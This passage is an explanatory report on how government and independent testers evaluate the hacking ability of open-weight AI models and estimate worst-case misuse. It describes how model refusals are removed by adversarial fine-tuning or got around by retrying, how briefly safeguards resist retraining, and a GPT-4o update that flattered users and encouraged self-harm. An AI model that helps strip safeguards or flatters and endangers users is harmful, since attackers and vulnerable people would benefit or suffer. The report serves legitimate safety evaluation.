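# Cyber risks of newly released open-weight AI models, and what evaluators learn in the weeks after release

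## What open weights are and how a model's hacking ability is tested

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights, run the model privately and modify it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a chat app or an API (a channel through which other programs send the model requests). Both kinds of model write and analyse software, and much of that skill carries over to attacking it. Once a capable model's weights are public, its developer cannot see who is using a copy for an attack or take the copy back.

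Publishing a model's weights also has benefits. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that users can host the model privately, without sending data to the provider, and can keep using it even if the provider changes or retires it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires the weights.

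Many of these models have two release dates: the interface release, when people can first use the model through the developer's own app or API, and the weights release, when they can download it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, opened its model Kimi K3 to users on July 16, 2026 and then planned to publish the weights by July 27, according to CAISI (2026), a US government testing centre. A later version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in October, with its weights in November. Between the two dates, such a model is effectively closed, since the developer can still monitor requests, block a customer or switch the model off. The weights release date therefore matters most for misuse.

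### Which safeguards survive publication

Some safeguards against misuse work only while the developer controls access to the model. These include filters that scan requests and answers, monitoring, account bans and withdrawal of the model. A developer can keep filtering and monitoring its own service after publishing the weights, but anyone with a downloaded copy can run the model without that service.

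Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and the result of that training is stored in the weights, so every copy includes it. Anyone with a copy can also train the model further, which can remove the refusals, often easily, according to AISI. Further training that removes a model's refusals or increases a harmful ability is called adversarial fine-tuning. Some developers have tried it on their own models before release to estimate the worst case.

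When somebody discovers a new way around a closed model's safeguards, the developer can fix them for all users at once. The developer can't fix copies of an open-weight model that are already on other people's machines, and the owners of those machines can pass the copies on. A worrying test result before the weights are released can still lead the developer to delay or change the model, but after release it is useful mainly to people who have to defend against attacks that use the model.

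### Who does the testing

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of two government bodies that often test open-weight models. It is part of the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. AISI has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, when its tests consisted of questions in a chat window.

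Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its 2026 assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared under that name. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches an executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) described the order's effects on another agency. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials.

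The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists among its duties assessing "adversary" systems and the state of international competition, and working for American dominance of international standards. That remit is relevant to the centre's comparisons of Chinese and American models, though it ran the Kimi K3 tests jointly with AISI, and partly on a public benchmark that others can repeat. Once a model's weights are out, both bodies can download it like anyone else, without an agreement with the developer.

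### Can do, will do, and what an attacker can do

Reports on a new model tend to conflate what the model can do when nothing restricts it, what it will agree to do, and what an attacker can do with it.

Testers measuring what a model can do try to prevent refusals, because a refused task otherwise looks like a failed one. In their joint work on Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI tested the American closed models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have. Scores from such a test are a fair comparison of ability but not of access, because anyone can download the open-weight model that was tested, while ordinary customers may be unable to get the closed models without safeguards.

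A model's willingness to attempt a task matters a good deal if the model is closed, but rather little in the long run if its weights are open, because users can train the refusals away. Retraining is often unnecessary. When one open-weight model refused some tasks, AISI got past the refusals by trying those tasks a few more times.

What an attacker can do with a model also depends on the attacker's skill, money and choice of target. Evaluators call the extra ability a person gains from a model "uplift". Methods for measuring it are still being developed, and the American centre has a draft guide on the subject open for public comment until February 22, 2027. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* examines uplift for people without hacking experience. The tests below mostly measure how far a model gets without human help when given a computer, a set of tools and a goal.

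A model has no single level of ability, because how well it performs depends on how it is set up and tested. A language model only produces text, so to act it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through a better harness, better prompts, further training or more computing power. Testers usually limit computing power with a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

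The token budget affects test results more than it used to. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments by AISI and Irregular, another tester of AI models on cyber tasks. Models released since November 2025 could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling brought roughly the same absolute gain in the success rate. An attempt at the higher limit cost around $10 on average, which wouldn't stop an attacker, but an evaluator's costs add up because it runs many tasks many times. A test failure therefore applies only to that budget and harness, and someone who spends more may get a different result.

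### Tests of single skills

Narrow cyber tasks are self-contained tests of one security skill. A common form is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness to read a secret string, the flag, hidden on the target system. AISI's tasks cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (flaws that can be used to break a program's security), reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code), attacks on websites, and cryptography.

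AISI uses 70 of its 96 tasks for comparisons over time, divided into four levels of difficulty. Eighteen are at the "technical non-expert" level, within reach of someone like a data analyst who knows little about security. Another 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 require an expert with more than ten. In its July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI gave each model five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Because the expert level has only eight tasks, each one accounts for up to 12.5 percentage points of a model's score at that level.

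AISI also rates the difficulty of these tasks in hours of expert work. It timed human experts on over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve, so the suite measures little about how models handle longer work. AISI deliberately keeps the cap of 2.5 million tokens low. This understates what recent models can do but keeps their results comparable with those of older models. Without the cap, the strongest models solve so many tasks that the suite can't measure the limits of their ability.

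Competition puzzles are idealised, and researchers have increasingly turned to flaws in real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 such flaws in 188 projects from the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs to find ones that break them. In the standard task, the model receives a short description of a flaw and the program's source code from before the repair, and must write an input that makes the program crash. It can submit an attempt, look at the output and try again. The grader runs each input on the old and repaired versions. An attempt succeeds if only the old version crashes, because this links the crash to that flaw.

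A high CyberGym score reflects skill at reproducing known flaws rather than discovering unknown ones. In the standard task, the model gets a description of the flaw's approximate location, type and cause. Discovery is a separate setting, level 0, in which the model gets only the code. Levels 2 and 3 are easier than the standard task because level 2 adds the record of the crash and level 3 also adds the repair. The standard task still takes substantial work. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. Their study also found 34 previously unreported flaws, partly through open-ended searches and partly by accident, when an agent trying to reproduce one flaw hit another.

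CyberGym covers only memory-safety errors, which are mistakes in how a program handles its memory, mostly in C and C++ code. Such errors make up more than 70% of the severe flaws in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, but break-ins through stolen passwords or badly configured servers don't involve them. A model may also have seen older flaws in its training data. Wang and colleagues tested for this with 139 newer cases and found no strong effect. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, combines the stages by requiring agents to discover, demonstrate and repair flaws. It covers 920 flaws in 139 projects.

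An exploit is a working program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain something the attacker should not have. Building one against modern software can be much harder than causing a crash. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) aims to measure how far a model can get from a crash to a working exploit. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code in Google's Chrome browser, all reported in 2024 or later. The model gets a description of the flaw and the code of the repair, and has to build an exploit that works against V8 as Google ships it, with the defences left on. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws, which gives some idea of the difficulty.

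Lee and Brumley grade each attempt on 16 milestones in five tiers. In the lowest tier, the model only has to make V8 execute the lines that the repair changed. In the second, it must trigger the flaw. In the third, it must use the flaw to read or alter memory in a controlled way inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off region meant to contain the damage. The fourth requires similar access to memory outside the sandbox. In the fifth, the model takes control of what the program does next and finally reaches arbitrary code execution, the most severe result of an exploit, in which the attacker can run any code on the target.

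The grading is automatic. For the upper tiers, the grader sets fresh random values in each of three rounds, and a milestone counts only if the model's exploit works in all three, which rules out lucky guesses and memorised addresses. Each model gets three runs per flaw, and Lee and Brumley count its best result, which is a suitable measure of danger because an attacker can also try three times. They limit each run to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. They chose this limit because a cap on cost or time would penalise models whose providers are expensive or slow. They also repeated the runs with coaching messages partway through, which helped some models and harmed others, so no single harness should be assumed to be neutral.

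A flaw with a published repair is still dangerous, because it remains open on every machine whose owner has not installed the update, and the repair shows attackers where to look. ExploitBench therefore tests for a real danger, but only in one well-defended program, and a high score does not show that a model can find its own way into an organisation's network.

### Cyber ranges and what they leave out

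A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a many-step attack by itself. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute moved toward ranges because capture-the-flag challenges were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines and take skilled people hours, days or weeks. A model might be able to do each step separately and still lose track partway through the full attack.

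The best-known of AISI's ranges is The Last Ones, which imitates a corporate network of about 20 hosts (computers) spread over 4 subnets (separate sections). The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network. Its goal, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must survey the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer software. It has standard security-testing tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the allowance in AISI's July comparison on narrow tasks. No model can process that much text at once, so the harness periodically condenses the earlier part of the record.

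AISI usually reports the average number of steps a model completes over ten runs, and separately how many runs reached the end. The steps are not equal units of work, as TechInformed notes. Later ones require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that stops at step 16 has done well under half the work. A model may stop because it lacks the security skill for that step or because it can't keep a long plan going, and the stopping point doesn't show which. AISI also treats its range comparisons as weaker evidence than its narrow tasks because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

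The larger limitation is that nobody defends The Last Ones, and it has none of the defensive software that a well-run company would install. Models are not penalized for actions noisy enough to set off an alarm, so the results don't show whether they could avoid detection. The designers also built in a complete route from the starting point to the goal. A real network may have no such route, and an intruder can't know in advance whether it does. The test also leaves out getting the first foothold, which can be a serious obstacle in a real attack. For these reasons, AISI and CAISI say that a model that completes the range can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when somebody directs it to and gives it access, but they make no such claim about well-defended systems.

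These omissions make a model look more dangerous than it would be against a guarded network. A limited token budget and a plain harness make it look less dangerous, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Testing on defended ranges would answer part of that question. RAND has called for tests with active defenders, and AISI announced in spring 2026 that it would build ranges with live monitoring and incident response. By December it had three new ranges with stronger security measures, which it describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

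## 2024 and 2025: estimating the worst case before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to judge what strangers could do with them. Strangers can retrain the model, build a better harness and spend more on each attempt than the developer did in testing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore asks developers to consider a range of modified versions, and treats an ordinary test score as only a lower bound on the worst case. The main attempts to improve on that lower bound date from 2024 and 2025. The models they tested are long out of date, but the methods and most of the objections still apply.

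A developer that gets this estimate wrong can't withdraw an open-weight model after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025 that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

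An estimate of the worst case has to stay true for as long as somebody keeps a copy of the weights, including against methods that nobody has invented yet, because people can find ways to get more out of the same weights. Casper and colleagues point to work in which a little extra training and longer reasoning raised a model well above its advertised ability. A release may also contribute to harm even if nobody uses the model for an attack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

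Until a model's weights are released, only its developer can retrain it freely. This limit on outside testers, who work through the model's interface, became important with Kimi K3 in July 2026. The developer, which has the strongest interest in releasing the model, therefore has to estimate the worst case.

### Marginal risk

Much of the 2024 debate was about what to compare open-weight models with. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed assessing marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. An open model adds little marginal risk if a free hacking tool already does the same job just as well.

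Kapoor and colleagues' procedure has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could respond to it, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stressed that these gaps made the six studies insufficient as evidence of added risk, but did not make them wrong.

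Kapoor and colleagues analyzed one cyber threat themselves, the automated search for vulnerabilities. Attackers already had tools for this, including programs that feed software random inputs and a free attack kit called Metasploit. Defenders could run the same tools and pay outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. It was also unclear whether closed models were much safer, since security engineers routinely search code for flaws and a provider may not be able to tell them from attackers.

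Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, on the stated assumptions that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That last assumption now looks doubtful, or at least needs fresh evidence. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, in two closed models. Developers can still use the six steps, but they can't rely on the 2024 conclusion for a 2026 release. That conclusion also covered only one threat, and Kapoor and colleagues noted that others, such as writing malware, need their own analysis.

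Marginal risk has an inherent weakness as a measure because the baseline moves. Once a model is out, the next developer counts it as existing technology when making the comparison. Each release can then seem to add little risk, even if the total is more than anyone would have accepted at the start. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and argues that companies or regulators must first set a level of risk they will tolerate.

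The US government adopted the same concept. In October 2023, an order by President Biden asked the Commerce Department for advice on models with published weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took on the work and received 332 public comments. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), published that July, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA advised the government not to restrict weights for the time being, but to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and keep the ability to act.

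NTIA wrote that the marginal risk in hacking "remains unclear". It thought attackers might gain the most in the near term in phishing and other ways of deceiving people. But it observed that modifying a published model takes far fewer resources than training a new one, and that groups that attack regularly may have the data and practice environments to modify one well.

NTIA's plan has a timing problem, which the agency partly acknowledged. Restrictions work best before an ability appears in an open-weight model, because afterwards the ability may be impossible to remove. But the evidence for a restriction may not appear until somebody has built a model with that ability. NTIA's answer was to watch closed models. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI later measured this lag for hacking. Watching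 closed models gives governments some warning, but they can't learn from it how much further an attacker could push a particular model by retraining it.

### What eight GPU-hours can add

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much an attacker could improve a model for very little money. They argued that hacking lends itself to this kind of improvement because a computer can easily check whether the model has found the flag, so no expert is needed to sort good attempts from bad ones. The profits from crime also give attackers a reason to pay for the computing.

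In Wei and colleagues' scheme, an attacker can vary five things. During the attack, the attacker can give the model more tries, allow it more rounds in each try, or have it rewrite its own instructions after a failure. Before the attack, the attacker can retrain the model on its own successful runs or have it redesign the workflow in its harness. Wei and colleagues found that none of seven earlier evaluations had tried rewriting instructions, retraining or redesigning the workflow, and several had varied only the number of tries.

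For their own test, the researchers used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The main trial used capture-the-flag challenges from a competition for high-school students. After dropping 10 unsolvable challenges, the researchers used 54 for practice and 36 for the test. The model got no help from human experts or stronger models. The computing budget was 8 hours on one H100, a graphics processor (GPU) used for AI work, or the equivalent, which cost less than $36.

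With up to 20 rounds of action, the unimproved model solved 58% of the test challenges on a single try. The best method within the budget was rewriting the instructions, which raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 80%, and beat trying again. Retraining also helped, even though Wei and colleagues had only 33 successful runs to train on. Training longer on the same runs made the model's attempts more alike, so extra tries brought fewer new solutions.

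Part of the headline gain comes from counting several tries instead of one. Evaluators call the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds pass@k. If a model succeeds in c of n recorded runs, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a model solves a challenge in 3 of 12 runs. Its pass@1 is 25%, but its pass@5 is 84%, with no change to the model. An attacker is entitled to count this way if the target allows repeated attempts.

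A person looking for flaws in a downloaded program can restart it as often as necessary, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, and a network may block an intruder's address. Wei and colleagues call these latter targets stateful, because they keep a record of what has happened, and assume that an attacker gets only one try. Preparation can still help against stateful targets, but it takes more computing than retrying does. The largest gains in the study therefore apply more to work on copied software than to a break-in on a live system.

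The results on 36 school-level challenges show that a fixed test can miss a large improvement that costs very little, though they can't show that a model is dangerous. Wei and colleagues asked evaluators, at a minimum, to keep raising the number of tries and rounds until the score stops rising, and to publish the evidence that it has stopped.

### OpenAI trains gpt-oss to attack

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI considered a much richer attacker. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested the result. They call this malicious fine-tuning, a form of adversarial fine-tuning. Their imagined attacker has technical expertise, good training systems and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch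 but could train it much further. The team simulated the attacker using OpenAI's most effective internal methods.

They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. To remove refusals, they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with mild adjustments the model kept its general ability.

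To improve its hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, including high-school and college-level ones, and gave it a command line, security tools and a web browser. They blocked websites that contained solutions. For the final test, they used professional-level challenges that the model had not trained on, plus five small cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

The researchers compared gpt-oss with o3, one of OpenAI's most capable closed models at the time. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model is "High" in hacking if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and the company had judged o3 to be below that level. If gpt-oss stayed below o3 even after this training, it would also be below High.

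gpt-oss did stay below that level after the training. The training appeared to improve its score on professional challenges slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. On the ranges, every model, including o3, scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Other techniques, such as training gpt-oss on successful runs by a precursor of o3, added no more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues had a partial explanation for why the retraining improved hacking so little. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from web browsing. In the hacking tests, gpt-oss had never refused a task, so removing refusals couldn't help. Browsing didn't help much either, as the retrained model left the browser unused in 74% of cases and found something useful with it only 4% of the time. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or giving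 up on a promising approach too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

They also estimated what persistence would achieve, by fitting the success rate after k tries to this curve:

success rate in percent = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one try, and α accounts for how much the tries resemble each other. If α is 1, the tries are independent, and if it is lower, each new try adds less. On this curve, gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Wallace and colleagues thought a well-funded group could afford that when searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many tries would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Wei and colleagues had drawn much the same distinction three months earlier.

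### How far the gpt-oss result reaches

The study by Wallace and colleagues is good evidence about attackers in the summer of 2025, because one of the best-equipped teams in the world, using training methods few criminals could match, did not get gpt-oss to the level of a closed model already on sale. Earlier open-weight releases had typically come with figures on how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues instead measured what a retrained copy could do, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

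Still, a team that tries hard and fails has not established the most a model can do. The training set was strong on cryptography, for example, but contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The harness was also simple, and Wallace and colleagues cite research in which more elaborate ones, which track progress and assign subtasks, improved results. A better harness might well prevent failures they saw, such as a model losing track of time or abandoning a good approach, and anyone who builds one can try it on the published weights.

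Outsiders also cannot check how thorough OpenAI's training effort was, because the company described it only in outline and kept the retrained weights to itself. Both choices were sensible, since publishing the full details or the weights would help attackers. SecureBio, a non-profit group, ran separate biology tests, but the paper reports no equivalent for hacking.

In biology, the team compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1-0528 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but in hacking they compared it only with o3, a closed model. The study shows that gpt-oss trailed o3 in hacking, but it did not measure what gpt-oss added to the open-weight models that attackers already had, so there is little evidence behind its estimate of marginal risk in hacking.

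Comparisons with existing models become outdated as models improve. In August 2025, finding that gpt-oss was no better than o3 was reassuring because o3 couldn't complete an easy cyber range without hints. By July 2026, an open-weight model could get partway through The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, on its own. This may not matter much any more for gpt-oss, because an attacker can pick a stronger model, but it matters a lot for developers who repeat the method, since they have to choose a new baseline each time. If the baseline is always the latest model, a series of modest releases could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single comparison showing a large jump. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

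### Few developers have followed

OpenAI hoped that other developers would use its study as guidance. Casper and colleagues looked for signs of this in the documentation of ten popular model families released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations as of October 15 that year. They found tests under adversarial fine-tuning or any other tampering only in the documentation for gpt-oss, and they found no mention of training to resist tampering or of a staged release in any of the ten. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may have done such work without reporting it, but outsiders cannot use unreported results.

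Part of the reason may be that the science is immature. Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, from choosing training data to tracking copies after release. Four of them concern testing under tampering. Researchers have no standard set of tests and no agreed measure of an attacker's effort, which they variously count in training steps, text, computing power or money. Most studies look at fine-tuning, although people can also alter a model by merging it with another, compressing it or cutting parts out. Even a single kind of fine-tuning has so many settings that no one can try them all, and researchers don't yet know which ones they can safely skip. Thousands of modified models are also in circulation, far more than anyone can test this way.

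Safeguards that survived retraining would make the worst case easier to estimate. Developers often report that their safeguards withstand adversarial fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But when other researchers attack the same safeguards, the best last only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat even a safeguard that lasted thousands of steps.

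Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has given better results in some biology studies. It is still unclear whether developers can filter out hacking material without the model also losing skills that defenders need. Kimi K3.1 Pro became a test case for this in late 2026.

In 2026, Thinking Machines, an American AI company, came closest to repeating OpenAI's approach with its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company adversarially fine-tuned versions of both models. It also brought in an outside group, FAR.AI, to look for dangerous hacking abilities, a step OpenAI had not reported taking.

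The outside testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models already made possible. That finding is useful as a measure of marginal risk, but it was less reassuring in 2026 than it would have been a year earlier, because open-weight models had become much better at hacking since gpt-oss. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* was still urging developers to treat adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release.

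### Testing after release: Kimi K2 Thinking

When a developer publishes no such estimate, outsiders can run their own tests once the weights are out. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. CAISI tested it that month and published the results on December 12, five weeks after the release. It reported scores on two public hacking benchmarks, CVE-Bench and Cybench. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in real web applications, and Cybench consists of 40 challenges from four capture-the-flag competitions.

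| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench (% solved) | Cybench (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Opus 4 (Anthropic) | closed | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | open | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | open | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | open | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | open | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | open | 26.7 | 16.7 |

CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and behind the leading American models. On the hacking benchmark CVE-Bench, it solved more than any other open-weight model in the comparison. But on Cybench, another hacking benchmark, it tied with DeepSeek V3.1 and trailed gpt-oss by almost ten points, or about four challenges.

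These were ordinary capability scores, and none was for a version retrained for attack. They came sooner and from a more independent source than most developers' own figures, but they are still a lower bound on capability. AISI acknowledged that its tests of open-weight models in July 2026 probably also understated the models' full ability slightly, because it had made no special effort to elicit it.

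CAISI also counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Over each model's first month, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. This suggests that fewer people were building on the model, but low downloads offer little protection against a capable attacker, who needs only one copy.

CAISI's table also compares gpt-oss with another open-weight model on cyber tasks, which OpenAI's study did not. gpt-oss scored higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 on both benchmarks, by about 6 points on CVE-Bench and 14 on Cybench. This suggests that its release gave attackers somewhat more help than R1-0528 had. OpenAI had used R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking as its open-weight baselines in biology, but the last two are not in CAISI's table, so it doesn't show whether gpt-oss was the best open-weight model at hacking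 at the time.

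## April to July 2026: measuring how far open-weight models trail

From January to September 2025, the leading open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed models at hacking, according to AISI's internal tests. The exact size of the gap had little practical importance until April 2026, when two closed models became the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network.

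### The jump in closed models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, on April 7, 2026, and gave selected organisations access to find and fix flaws in their own software. AISI gave an early version ten attempts at The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network. It was the first model to finish the attack, which it did three times, and it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, came next, averaging 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level narrow tasks, none of which any model had solved before April 2025.

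The early version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around operational technology (the computers that control industrial equipment). It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems. A newer version tested by AISI finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on April 23, finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

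Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above AISI's existing trend for the length of task, measured in hours of expert work, that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The two models exceeded both rates. AISI couldn't tell whether the results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because the models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its suite.

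Both models were closed, so the practical question was how soon anyone could download a model that could do the same things. AISI calls this interval "preparation time" for defenders, an idea very similar to the "policymaking runway" that NTIA proposed in 2024.

### How to calculate a lag

The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and that of the first open-weight model to match it on a given test. In practice, testers usually start from a new open-weight model, look for the earliest leading closed model with about the same score, and subtract:

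lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the matching closed model

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on June 16, 2026. On AISI's narrow tasks it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which had come out on February 5. The difference is 131 days, or 4.3 months, the figure that Clark, in *Import AI 465*, also gives for this pair. (Jack Clark, who writes that newsletter, is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

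The hard part of calculating the lag is matching models, because a new model rarely gets exactly the same score as an old one. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on the general-ability index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, had scored 153.5. Matching Kimi K2.6 to GPT-5 gives a lag of over eight months, while matching it to Gemini 3 Pro gives five. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wide enough to include the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later.

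A lag quoted to the nearest month can therefore look more precise than it is. It is also a poor measure of how much better the best closed model is, because it shows only how long ago closed models were at the open-weight model's level.

### AISI's July comparison

AISI published its first public estimate of the lag in July 2026. It had tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two models it considered most likely to lead the open-weight field when they came out. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April.

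On the 70 narrow tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 and to GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model released on the same day as Opus 4.6. This held at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. To check whether its cap of 2.5 million tokens had affected these results, AISI also ran the full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

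On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released on November 24, 2025, which puts the lag at 204 days, or just under seven months.

AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore combines two kinds of test, rather than giving a margin of error around one measurement. It also doesn't cover every result. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders at hacking even when it was new. On that test, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leading closed models by at least seven months, and probably more.

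Both open-weight models were further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks. AISI saw broadly similar results on its other ranges. Clark suspects that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. That would fit the results, but AISI's data can't confirm it.

AISI reported the 2025 lag of six to ten months only as a range from internal tests, without individual scores, so outsiders can't check how closely the models matched. The 2026 range is based on two models. There is reasonable evidence that the lag on narrow tasks had shortened, but much less evidence that it was shortening steadily.

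### CAISI's scale

On May 1, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. That was three months more than AISI later found on narrow tasks, but CAISI was measuring general ability. It used nine benchmarks across hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

To combine them, CAISI borrowed from item response theory, a method for marking exams in which both the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions are unknown. The models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. CAISI assumes that model i solves task j with this probability:

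p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

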